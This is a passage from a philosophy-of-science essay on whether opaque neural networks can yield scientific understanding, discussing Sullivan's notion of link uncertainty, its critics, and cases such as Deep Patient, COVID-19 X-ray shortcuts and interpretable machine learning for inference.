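Schelling's model shows that a model can be transparent and still fail to explain. Sullivan uses a small computing example to show that an opaque model can explain.

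The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. An iterative program keeps a running product, which goes 1, 2, 6, 24. A recursive program defines the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3, the factorial of 3 as 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on, and multiplies nothing until it reaches the factorial of 1. A programmer who wants to check progress has a reason to prefer the iterative version. But a climate scientist whose model needs factorials can ignore the difference, because both programs return the same number and the explanation of the climate stays the same. When the scientist knows what a step computes but not how the computer does it, Sullivan calls the step an implementation black box.

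These black boxes occur at different levels, since most steps of a program have steps of their own. A programmer may read the factorial routine without looking at how the machine multiplies. In Schelling's model, someone can know the rule but not which coins will move or in what order, and the order changes from one starting position to the next. Sullivan thinks this is harmless too, because the explanation depends on the pattern that emerges. It would be the same if the computer chose the next coin at random, so that nobody could predict the moves even in principle.

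At the highest level of opacity, people know only what goes in and what comes out. Sullivan accepts that this leaves little room for understanding. If all we knew about Schelling's program was that it turned scattered dots into clustered ones, we could learn nothing from it about preferences. But background knowledge can make up for some of the loss. For example, someone who knows what factorials are can recognize what a sealed box is doing when it turns 4 into 24 and 5 into 120.

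Sullivan's argument therefore requires that neural networks not be black boxes at the highest level. She points out that developers choose a network's layout and training procedure, rely on statistical theory to make it work on new cases, and test whether it does. They can also check it with saliency maps, although the tests by Adebayo and colleagues make these the least secure source of knowledge about the network. Sullivan thinks developers know enough to meet her requirement, even though they do not know what most of the weights contribute.

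### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan compares three deep neural networks to separate the effect of opacity from the effect of the link. She considers them equally opaque, so any difference in how much people can understand through them must come from something else.

| | Melanoma network | Deep Patient | Face network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Photographs of skin | Hospital records | Photographs from dating sites |
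| Task | Recognise melanoma, a skin cancer | Predict 78 medical problems | Tell gay people from straight people |
| Reported result | More accurate than dermatologists | 15% more accurate than its rivals | Right for 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women |
| Evidence for the link | Extensive | Patchy | Very little, and some against |

Doctors already decide whether to investigate a mole mainly by looking at it, and they have good scientific grounds for doing so. The melanoma network uses the same kind of information. Sullivan concludes that physicians can use the network to understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, even though they don't know what its weights do. Its developers trained it mostly on white skin, so it is unreliable for other patients. She treats this as a limit on which patients the understanding covers. Such limits are common in medicine, but she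 adds that this one raises ethical questions.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained a neural network called Deep Patient on the records of more than 700,000 people. They then gave it 76,214 patients' records up to 2013 and had it predict what doctors would diagnose in 2014. It did well even on schizophrenia, which physicians find hard to predict. "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work," said Joel Dudley, one of the researchers.

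Yet the network had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which ought to have been easy. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is a weak sign of illness. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only the diseases. In her view, the network gives a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from past records, and it suggests correlations for researchers to investigate. It does not yet help anyone understand why a patient develops schizophrenia, but clinical trials or long-term studies could change that by strengthening the link between the network and the disease.

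Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who described the face network in 2018, built it to find out whether a computer could identify sexual orientation from a face. They also wanted to support the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes homosexuality in men to unusually low exposure to androgens before birth, and in women to unusually high exposure. The theory predicts that gay people's features will be less typical of their sex.

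Sullivan rejects the inference from the network's success to the hormone theory. Wang and Kosinski themselves noted that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, and how a man trims his beard is not evidence about his hormones before birth. They also treated orientation as fixed and binary, assumed that people who are open about it online represent all gay people, and studied only white Americans. Other research counts against the hormone theory, or against the idea that gender-atypical traits are what matters. Sullivan thinks the network provides at most a how-possibly explanation of how one might identify people's declared orientation from photographs, and she reports that some critics doubt even that.

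The score is how often the network correctly identified the gay person in a pair of one gay and one straight person, given five photographs of each. The high scores do not support the theory, because a network that relied entirely on haircuts could score as well as one that relied on bone structure. Sullivan adds that if independent evidence had linked facial structure to the origins of sexual orientation, this network could have helped people understand those origins while being just as opaque.

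Sullivan's comparison supports the claim that the link matters, but it gives weaker support to the claim that opacity doesn't. First, the understanding in the melanoma case may come from dermatology alone. Without the network, a doctor could still explain that a mole needs a biopsy because its border is irregular. Sullivan replies that the network can also discover new visual patterns, but somebody would then have to find out what those patterns are. Second, her objection to the face network depends on knowing that it used grooming and photographic conventions. Without some knowledge of what the network had learned, nobody could have said exactly why the link to hormones was missing.

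### Two theses

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart divide Sullivan's view into two claims:

- **Positive thesis:** to understand a phenomenon with a machine learning model, people need a suitable link between the model and the phenomenon.
- **Negative thesis:** they do not need to understand how such models work any better than they do now.

Räz and Beisbart argue that the negative thesis is either false or too weak to be interesting, but they do not dispute the positive one. They observe that Sullivan's three cases could support only the positive thesis. All three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them cannot show whether a less opaque network would have given more understanding.

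They also deny that a network is like a factorial program. Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits from pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10²³⁶. If we say that the network computes the correct digit for each picture, nobody can write down the rule that assigns those digits, whereas the rule for factorials fits on one line. We know the rule for digits only through examples, 70,000 in the standard collection. If we say instead that the network computes whatever function its weights determine, including its mistakes, that function is too complicated to know as we know factorials, and even researchers cannot always predict how a small change to a picture will affect the result.

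So a climate scientist who ignores how her computer multiplies knows exactly what she is ignoring, unlike a doctor who uses Deep Patient. Räz and Beisbart argue that Schelling's model is also a poor comparison, because Schelling chose its simple rules himself, while a network acquires its rules in training. They are right about both analogies. Sullivan could answer that she needs only the general point that some hidden details are harmless. That point still holds, but it does not show that a network's hidden details are harmless.

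### How much do the three networks explain?

Räz and Beisbart next ask what people have gained from networks like Deep Patient. They find three achievements in Sullivan's examples and argue that each falls well short of explaining a phenomenon.

Neural networks predict accurately, but an accurate prediction need not contain an explanation, even though an explanation must fit the facts it explains. If Deep Patient correctly predicts that a patient will develop schizophrenia, the patient learns nothing from the prediction about why.

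Networks may also provide how-possibly explanations. Räz and Beisbart doubt that these bring much understanding of the world, since the mechanism described may not be the real one. They also argue that Deep Patient does not provide a how-possibly explanation. Sullivan says that it explains how one model can predict many diseases, but this is a fact about prediction. A how-possibly explanation of schizophrenia would have to identify something that could cause it, as Schelling's model identifies a preference that could cause segregation. This argument is among their best, and it does not depend on how we define "understanding".

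Finally, networks can help researchers find hypotheses worth testing. Räz and Beisbart value this role and accept that it may lead to understanding later, but a network can play it without being accurate. They also accept that networks can increase objectual understanding of a subject by revealing correlations, much as sorting animals into species helps biologists before anyone can explain why the species differ.

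If the negative thesis amounts only to this, Räz and Beisbart are willing to grant it. They reject it for the kind of understanding that consists in having a nearly correct explanation of why the phenomenon occurs. Sullivan seems to mean that kind, because she adopts the slogan "explaining why helps us to understand why".

### Why networks generalize

Their main argument concerns how well networks do on new cases, which computer scientists call generalization. It runs roughly as follows:

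1. To explain with a network how something actually happens, people need to know that its predictions rest on features that matter in the world, and not on accidents of the data.
2. To know that, they need to understand why the network generalizes.
3. Nobody understands this well enough at present.
4. Their poor understanding of networks therefore limits how well they can explain the world with them.

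In support of the third step, Räz and Beisbart cite an experiment, published in 2017, in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels in standard image collections, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled a lorry. Networks still learned to give nearly every training picture its assigned label, which they could do only by memorizing, and they did badly on new pictures. Networks trained on the true labels do well on new pictures, so they must have found a real pattern. It is puzzling that a network able to memorize everything finds the pattern instead, because the established theory explained generalization by limits on what a model could fit, and these networks seemed to have no such limits. In a 2021 update, Zhang and colleagues reported significant progress but no full mathematical account.

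Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reviewed the field five years later. They are optimistic about where it is heading, but they describe current understanding as "primitive" and say that practitioners still find their methods mostly by trial and error. They organize the progress so far into five groups:

- simplified networks whose training theorists can work out exactly;
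- limiting cases, such as networks with infinitely many units in each layer, that are easier to analyse than real ones;
- simple laws for overall quantities, such as how performance improves with scale;
- accounts of the settings that developers choose, such as how large a step to take at each update;
- behaviour that recurs across different networks and tasks.

Some of this work bears on Zhang's puzzle. If theorists remove the nonlinear functions from a network's units, they can often solve the equations for its training. Such a network learns the strongest regularity in the data first and weaker ones later. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones, and researchers have suggested that this helps them separate real patterns from noise. For another kind of simplified network, theorists can use its design and data to predict how large its errors will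 be on new cases, but their theory leaves out how real networks develop new internal features during training. Simon and colleagues report that no unified framework yet covers fully nonlinear networks.

Räz and Beisbart's third step therefore still holds, though less firmly than when they wrote. They hoped for theorems that limit how badly a network can do in the worst case, since a network with such a guarantee would probably not depend on accidents. Simon and colleagues find that theorists now favour accurate predictions of the average case instead, and describe coarse statistics of training rather than individual weights. They compare this theory to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Such a theory could eventually explain why networks like Deep Patient usually generalize, but still leave open whether Deep Patient itself follows diseases or doctors' orders.

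### The asthma patients

The argument's second step is harder to defend, and an example that both sides use shows why. Sullivan describes it in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*. Medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The most accurate model was a neural network. But another team used the same data to train a model made of readable rules, one of which classed patients with asthma as low-risk.

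The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death was true of the records, because doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and most of them survived as a result. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The researchers assumed the neural network had probably learned the same rule, and decided not to use the network.

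Räz and Beisbart treat the asthma case as one of spurious correlation, which better knowledge of generalization would help people avoid. Yet the pattern would have continued among new patients as long as doctors kept treating asthma in the same way. A network that had learned the pattern could generalize perfectly to those patients and go wrong only when the hospital changed the treatment. A theorem guaranteeing good performance on new patients from the same hospitals would therefore have applied to the dangerous network as well as to any safe one. So understanding why a network generalizes is not always what people need, and in this case they needed to know that it predicted better outcomes for patients with asthma.

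Räz and Beisbart anticipate the objection that this question is about the link, not the model. They reply that nobody can answer it without knowing which features the network uses and how it combines them, which are facts about the network. They conclude more generally that link uncertainty cannot be cleanly separated from understanding of the model. As people learn how a network's patterns relate to the world, they usually understand the network better. Given some knowledge of the world, learning how the network works can also reduce link uncertainty.

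The asthma case supports them. The researchers discovered the problem by combining a fact about a model (the rule it had learned) with a fact about the world (asthma patients went to intensive care). They would have had no reason to suspect the network without seeing the rule, and might have published the rule as a medical discovery if they hadn't known about intensive care. Sullivan's interpretation of the case as an attempt to reduce link uncertainty is also accurate, but the attempt worked only because the researchers had a readable model to examine.

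The same case also shows that understanding a model is different from understanding what it models, even if one depends on the other. A person can know everything about the lender's model and nothing about borrowers. Räz and Beisbart's conclusion is best read as a claim about how people find things out. It undermines the negative thesis only if people currently know too little about a network to establish the link, which may be true of some networks but not others.

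### What must people know about a network?

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, try to identify which details of a model people can safely ignore. A passenger can ignore the colour of the ink on a subway map, but a map that connected the stations wrongly would be useless. They think that many of the functions a network approximates may turn out not to matter for a given purpose, but that these functions, unlike the ink, are not automatically irrelevant. They also argue that studying a network's hidden layers directly can improve understanding of the phenomenon being modelled, because it reveals how the network organizes the relevant information.

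Sullivan replies in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that whether a fact about a model is relevant depends on what someone is trying to understand. Even the choice of programming language matters to someone who wants to know why a system fails in use, because some languages prevent errors that others allow.

Shech and Tamir also divide link uncertainty into two kinds. People may lack evidence that the model has any empirical connection to its target, or the data and the model may misrepresent the target. Sullivan accepts this distinction as useful and applies it to the pneumonia network. The network had found a real connection, but it represented patients' risk under hospital care, while doctors wanted to know their risk at home.

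She is less happy with their suggestion that machine learning models help us understand relationships among the features in the data, and that we should not expect causal explanations from them as well. She thinks this makes the model the thing to understand, whereas scientists use such relationships to learn about something else. The network prompts an explanation, which researchers then complete with outside evidence. But she concedes that the features a network relies on matter more for establishing the link than its programming language does. She now considers the central question to be which aspects of a model people must know about to reduce link uncertainty in a given case, a question Räz and Beisbart could accept as it stands.

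Boge offers part of an answer by distinguishing two dimensions of a network's opacity. One concerns how the network learns and is close to what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity. The other concerns what it has learned, meaning the features of the data that make its predictions succeed. Boge argues that researchers can investigate either without the other.

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby studied how networks learn by measuring, throughout training, how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct output. They used artificial patterns because their question did not depend on what the patterns represented. Spencer Chang and colleagues studied what a network had learned about simulated particle collisions, without examining its weights or training. They adjusted the data so that a chosen quantity, such as the mass of a particle, could no longer help to tell a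 new particle from the background, and then checked how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, adjusting for mass reduced the network to guessing. For another, the network could still partly tell the particle from the background until the researchers also adjusted for a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off.

Boge agrees with Sullivan that scientists can understand phenomena without knowing how a network learned, but considers ignorance of what it learned more serious, because the network's weights do not stand for anything. In the equation for a swinging spring, by contrast, one symbol represents friction and another frequency, so a physicist can read off what affects the motion. Scientists have to interpret a network using their knowledge of its inputs and outputs.

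Chang and colleagues could do this because they had simulated the particles and knew which quantities to try. Boge worries about discoveries where nobody has that advantage. A network that sorts collisions into groups without any labels might separate out a few that come from an unknown particle, and physicists might have no concept for what those collisions share. Developing one could take a long time, as it did with Michael Faraday's idea of magnetic lines of force, which took about two decades to develop fully. The network's success would then come long before any understanding of the phenomenon, and measuring its accuracy more carefully would not help physicists reach that understanding sooner.

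### Patterns without mechanisms

Sullivan extends the comparison with Schelling in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, arguing that machine learning models in science work as highly idealized toy models. Jensen (2026) rejects the comparison in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, arguing that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain and so leads people to expect too much of them. Jensen would classify them as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity in the observations without explaining what produces it.

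A standard example from physics is the Rydberg formula of 1888, which gives the wavelengths *λ* of the light that hydrogen emits:

1/*λ* = *R*(1/*m*² − 1/*n*²)

Here *R* is a constant of about 10.97 million per metre, and *m* and *n* are whole numbers with *n* larger than *m*. With *m* = 2 and *n* = 3, the formula gives about 656 nanometres, the wavelength of the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Physicists could predict the lines very precisely with this formula but did not know why it involved whole numbers. Niels Bohr proposed an explanation in 1913, in which electrons give off light as they jump between fixed orbits.

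Nobody in 1888 doubted that the formula was linked to hydrogen, because Rydberg had fitted it to measured lines, but physicists lacked a mechanism to explain it. Jensen thinks people who use machine learning are in a similar position. A network finds dependencies in real data, but its users are uncertain about the causal mechanisms behind them. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. Schelling's model has the opposite problem, since it specifies a mechanism but did not come from data about any city.

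This describes Deep Patient better than Sullivan's comparison does. The network learned from real patients' records, so its patterns do exist in those records, but the reason for them is missing. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine learning models with phenomenological models. They argue that people build machine learning models mostly without using the theories of the relevant science, which helps explain why the predictions come without a mechanism.

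But mechanism uncertainty does not entirely replace link uncertainty. The face network's patterns were real in photographs from dating sites, and the asthma pattern was real in hospital records. People also needed to know whether these patterns would hold outside the data, or whether they concerned the right thing. Rydberg faced less of this uncertainty because hydrogen emits the same light everywhere.

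Uncertainty about mechanisms is also hard to remove. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when models learn from large sets of indirect measurements, many incompatible mechanisms fit the observed relationships about equally well. Accurate predictions and coherent explanations are then weak evidence for any one of them. Suppose borrowers with debts above 20 often default. Their repayments may be using up their income, or illness may have caused both the debts and the missed payments. The lender's records could look the same either way, but paying off a borrower's debt would prevent the default only if the repayments were the cause.

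### A disagreement about networks or about a word?

Part of the dispute is verbal. Sullivan and her critics agree that Deep Patient does not explain why anyone develops schizophrenia, but that it can suggest hypotheses. Sullivan calls this understanding of possibilities. Räz and Beisbart call it useful guidance and perhaps some objectual understanding, and reserve the stronger term for people who have roughly the right explanation. The two sides would disagree less if both distinguished between helping to find an explanation and providing one.

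They would still disagree about how much anyone must know about a network before using it to explain something. Clark knew what to look for when he tested Schelling's model, because its rule is based on a preference about neighbours. A doctor who knows only that Deep Patient is accurate can test its predictions on more patients, but she cannot test whether the patterns it relies on reflect causes of schizophrenia, because she does not know what the patterns are. The economist would have the same problem if she knew only that the lender's model predicts well. Once she learns that income stops affecting the prediction when debt passes 20, she can check whether heavily indebted people with high incomes repay.

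The economist can do this without knowing anything about the weights or why networks generalize. Sullivan is right about this much, and Räz and Beisbart ask for more than the economist needs. But the economist does need a functional understanding of the model, and Sullivan's critics are right that evidence about the world cannot replace it. Sullivan comes close to admitting this when she says that the model's high-level workings must be known.

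The remaining question is about particular networks, and a better definition of understanding would not answer it. Sullivan thinks developers generally know enough about what a trained network relies on, while Räz and Beisbart think they generally do not. When a network takes thousands of entries in a medical record as input, researchers may know for years that it is accurate before they can say what they should be testing.

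## Does a faithful explanation of an accurate model show how the world works?

The lender's network predicts repayment well, so it seems to have captured something true about borrowers, and the economist has a correct explanation of how it uses their incomes and debts. She may therefore conclude that income makes no difference to whether heavily indebted people repay, and she might think it unnecessary to check whether those with high incomes do.

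Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that researchers in many fields use explanation methods to find out which features predict outcomes such as crop yields, personality traits or seasonal rainfall. These researchers know that the methods describe only the model, but they often imply that the results hold for the world too. Oh and Jin argue that this inference from model to world is invalid, even if the model and the explanation are both perfect.

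### From the explanation to the model to the world

Oh and Jin write *f* for the phenomenon, which they treat as a function from conditions to outcomes. For the economist, *f* takes a borrower's circumstances and returns whether the borrower repays. Training produces a model *h*\*, which approximates *f*. An explanation method *E* then takes the model and produces an explanation, *g*\* = *E*(*h*\*). The three form a chain, with each arrow pointing from an approximation to the thing it approximates:

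*f* ← *h*\* ← *g*\*

Researchers check the first link by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. A good record gives them a reason to believe the next prediction. They check the second link by comparing the explanation with the model. But the economist wants to know the structure of *f*, by which Oh and Jin mean its causes and mechanisms, and how it would respond to changes. She has evidence that *h*\* gets the outcomes right and that *g*\* describes *h*\* correctly, but neither is evidence that *h*\* arrives at the outcomes the way the world does.

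Oh and Jin distinguish two conclusions a scientist might draw from the chain. The strong one is that the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works, and the weak one is that it offers a hypothesis about how the phenomenon could work. They reject the strong conclusion. They accept the weak one, but count an explanation as a serious hypothesis only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems people already understand, or leads to a test on the phenomenon itself. This condition is needed because a faithful explanation can identify features that nobody would consider causes, as happened when researchers examined networks that diagnose COVID-19.

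### X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned. They built two datasets from public collections and removed unsuitable images, such as side views.

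| | Images without COVID-19 | Images with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from 30,805 patients at one American hospital | 408 from 262 patients, taken from publications and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the same region |

Dataset I resembled the data the earlier groups had used. All its positive images came from one source and all its negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also distinguished the sick from the healthy. Networks trained on Dataset I did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did badly on Dataset I, although the Spanish images all came from one region.

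DeGrave and colleagues tested other possible reasons for the drop. One was that complex networks might be especially prone to learning accidental patterns in the data, but simpler models did no better. Another was that patients whose X-rays appear in publications might have more visible disease than patients diagnosed by a laboratory test. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

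They then used saliency maps to see what the networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, or the markers that show which side of the patient is which. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* had already reported in 2018 that metal markers made it trivial to identify the hospital system from an X-ray.

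A saliency map can be wrong about a network, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the maps by changing the images. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. After the swap, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much.

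So the maps were right about the markers, but Oh and Jin point out that they showed markers and lungs in the same way, as regions that mattered to the network. The researchers could tell that the markers had nothing to do with the disease because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

This case alone does not refute the economist's inference. Someone could reply that the networks were never reliable, since they failed at new hospitals, and that the inference is safe for a model that passes such tests.

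### A shortcut that works at every hospital

Oh and Jin reply by describing a shortcut that no such test would expose, and they give the positioning of patients for an X-ray as a possible example. In DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-positive images, the shoulders tended to appear near the top border. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. The difference in positioning appeared in both datasets, so a network that relied on it could keep some of its accuracy at new hospitals.

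Other shortcuts might do the same. Networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at new hospitals as well as familiar ones, so they could exploit any difference in how often men and women had the disease. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave gives the example of a network that recognises an elderly patient and infers that COVID-19 is more likely. The inference has some basis, but a doctor would assume that the network had detected something in the lungs.

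DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. Half of it disappeared at new hospitals, and shortcuts that carry over may explain part of what was left. They did not measure how large that part was. Oh and Jin's second case goes further than the data, by supposing that positioning matches the disease in every population that researchers can reach. Compare two networks, one of which reads the lungs and the other the shoulders:

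| Patient | Available for testing? | Network that reads the lungs | Network that reads the shoulders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, shoulders high | Yes | Sick | Sick |
| Healthy, shoulders low | Yes | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick, shoulders low | No | Sick | Healthy |
| Healthy, shoulders high | No | Healthy | Sick |

The networks disagree only about patients whom nobody can find. Testing at another hospital just adds patients from the first two rows, about whom the networks agree. To tell the networks apart, researchers need one of the missing cases. They could add signs of disease to an image without changing the shoulders, or find a ward that positions every patient identically. Either way, they need knowledge of the disease or the hospital that they cannot get from the network.

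A faithful explanation is more useful here than Oh and Jin's emphasis on testing may suggest. It would show that one network relies on lungs and the other on shoulders, and any radiologist would know which to prefer. The difficulty is greater in fields where nobody yet knows which features matter, and those are the fields where scientists are most likely to hope for discoveries.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they trust any network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one suspected shortcut. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the shortcut is present. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, researchers have to suspect a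 shortcut before they can build a detector for it, and a collection with no difference in sharpness may still have a difference in positioning.

### The same outputs by a different mechanism

In Oh and Jin's third case, the model relies on no shortcut and matches the phenomenon for every possible input. For example, suppose a woman puts 1 coin in a jar on the first day, 2 on the second, 3 on the third, and so on. A model predicts the number of coins after *n* days as *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is always correct. After 4 days, the jar holds 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 coins, and the model predicts 4 × 5/2 = 10. A faithful explanation of the model would describe it multiplying the number of days by the next number and halving the result, but the woman filled the jar by adding coins each day, without doing either.

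Another model might add the numbers one at a time, as the woman adds the coins. A faithful explanation of that model would also describe what happened to the jar. But a scientist who knows only the daily totals cannot tell which kind of model she has, because both kinds predict perfectly and have perfectly faithful explanations. If she believes the explanation and it happens to be true of the jar, Oh and Jin say that she was lucky and does not know it.

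They support this with the general principle that a scientist's credentials cannot justify her true belief if they would be just as good were the belief false. This principle is too strong, because a good medical test is positive for some healthy people, yet a positive result is still a reason to think that a patient is ill. A model's accuracy might likewise make it more probable that the model shares the phenomenon's structure. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models researchers might train share that structure, and that all of those 100 are accurate, as are 90 of the other 900. Then 100 of the 190 accurate models share the structure, so learning that a model is accurate would raise the chance that it does from 10% to 53%.

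Still, the scientist needs a reason to use the figure of one in ten. If nine in ten of the other models were accurate, the chance would rise only to 11%. She can't work out which figure is right from the model's accuracy or the explanation's faithfulness. So Oh and Jin are right that she needs a further premise about how models relate to the world, although that premise could be a probability.

### Does a model have to resemble the world?

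Sullivan (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Represent Their Targets?*, argues that a model can help people understand its target without resembling it. The melanoma network shrinks each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and processes it as a grid of colour values, which looks little like a mole. Sullivan compares this to a photograph with inverted colours, an example from the philosopher James Nguyen. Someone who knows the colours are inverted can learn the same things from it as from an ordinary photograph. On Nguyen's view, a model represents a target if people have a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the target.

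For the melanoma network, an explanation method would first identify the features that the network relied on. The key would then translate these into a cautious claim about moles, for instance that certain differences in pigment may indicate melanoma. Readers who reject Nguyen's view of representation can still accept Sullivan's second argument, that models with deliberate falsehoods can be useful whether or not they represent anything. On this view, we should ask where a network's falsehoods cause failures. Sullivan leaves open how to recognise those failures.

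We know the key to an inverted photograph because we know how cameras and image software work. With a network, the key is often what the scientist is trying to discover. DeGrave and colleagues completed the first step when they found that the markers mattered. Facts about the hospitals determined whether to translate "this marker" as a sign of disease or of a particular hospital. Sullivan accepts that the key may be unknown and that understanding requires evidence from outside the model. Oh and Jin cite her argument to support their own, since a network that can be useful without resembling its target can also predict well without resembling it.

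Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that people who use networks rarely translate anything. Someone who works with Schelling's checkerboard treats the coins as people and reasons about what they do, whereas someone who works with a standard network usually just reads off its prediction. Kieval doubts that explanation methods supply the missing translation, because they are mainly designed to explain the network.

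### Building knowledge into the model

Kieval thinks that networks can represent their targets when developers design them around existing theory. Kieval's example is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's network for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its design pushes its estimates of the distances between amino acids, the units of a protein, toward satisfying the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to C cannot be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Kieval argues that suitable constraints give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect that a network has learned real structure. The triangle inequality is weak evidence of this because it holds for any three points in space, so it rules out impossible shapes without showing how proteins fold.

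Stronger constraints might answer Oh and Jin's objection. Suppose the economist allows only models in which repayments reduce the money a borrower has left, and running out of money leads to default. If borrowers really work that way, a faithful explanation of her model will describe the real causes of default. Oh and Jin reply that she has added a claim about the world before training instead of afterwards. If the explanation reports the right causes, it does so because her assumption was correct.

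They add that the assumption fixes only the main steps. The model may still calculate how much money is left in a way that corresponds to nothing in a household's finances, which is the same problem as in the coin jar example, on a smaller scale. The economist could prevent this only by specifying every detail herself, and then she would learn nothing about the mechanism from the model.

She could learn more than this reply suggests. She did not assume how much money borrowers need to have left to avoid default, and training the model could provide an estimate. Physicists likewise assume the form of a law, use measurements to find its constants, and count the constants as discoveries. The economist's estimate would depend on her assumption, and the estimate might describe nothing real if illness were the actual cause of both debt and default. But a result that depends on a stated assumption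 can still be new.

### Is prediction enough?

Some philosophers would question whether the economist needs to know the mechanism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and Juan Durán has applied this idea to machine learning. Oh and Jin accept the idea for predictions. A doctor can reasonably believe a reliable network's diagnosis without knowing how the network made it.

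That is enough for someone who doesn't plan to intervene. If high shoulders accompanied COVID-19 at every hospital, a network that relied on shoulder position would diagnose patients correctly as long as hospitals kept positioning them the same way. But lowering a patient's shoulders would not treat the disease. Similarly, the lender only needs to predict who will default, while a government that wants fewer defaults needs to know what would change if it paid off people's debts or raised their incomes.

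### What a network can reveal about its data

Between predictions and mechanisms, there is a kind of claim that a network can support. Freiesleben and colleagues show how to use one to estimate associations in the world, with margins of error. They illustrate the method with a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills and maths skills go together. She has records from Portuguese schools, which grade from 0 to 20, and begins with a simple model:

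predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Each number in this model can be interpreted. The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, and the model predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with that grade. Each extra point in Portuguese is associated with another 0.77 points in maths, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91.

Laura then trains a three-layer network on everything in the records, such as age and parents' education. The average squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but the individual weights no longer stand for anything. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that studying the parts one by one would help. They mention a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, the bodies of cars, and bees. They therefore propose learning from the network as a whole, in five steps:

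1. **State the question mathematically.** Laura asks for the average maths grade *Y* of students with a given Portuguese grade *P*, written E[*Y* | *P*].
2. **Check that a perfect predictor could answer it.** The best predictor *m* uses all of a student's characteristics *X*. Averaging its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer, since E[*Y* | *P*] = E[*m*(*X*) | *P*].
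3. **Turn this into a procedure for any model.** Freiesleben and colleagues call such a procedure a property descriptor. They require that a model close to the perfect predictor should give an answer close to the true one.
4. **Estimate the answer from data.** Laura averages the network's predictions for the students in her records, along with copies whose Portuguese grades she has shifted by up to 3 points, because grades vary from day to day.
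5. **Work out the margin of error.** Some of the error comes from having limited data for the averages, and some from the network's own inaccuracy.

Laura finds a clear relationship for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range, there are too few students for a confident answer, and most of the uncertainty comes from the network.

The choice of students to average over matters. Suppose the network's predictions depend only on a student's Portuguese grade and on whether the student studies a lot:

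| Portuguese grade | Prediction, studies a lot | Prediction, studies little | Share who study a lot | Average for these students | Average if 40% studied a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 10 | 50% | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 9 | 6 | 10% | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Difference | 4 | 4 | | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The 5.2 is the answer to Laura's question about how students with these grades differ in maths. It partly reflects that students who are good at Portuguese tend to study more. The 4.0 measures how the network responds to the Portuguese grade alone. Someone auditing the network may want that figure. Many explanation methods produce such figures by combining characteristics in ways that may never occur in real people. Freiesleben and colleagues think much confusion comes from using a method designed for one of these purposes to serve the other.

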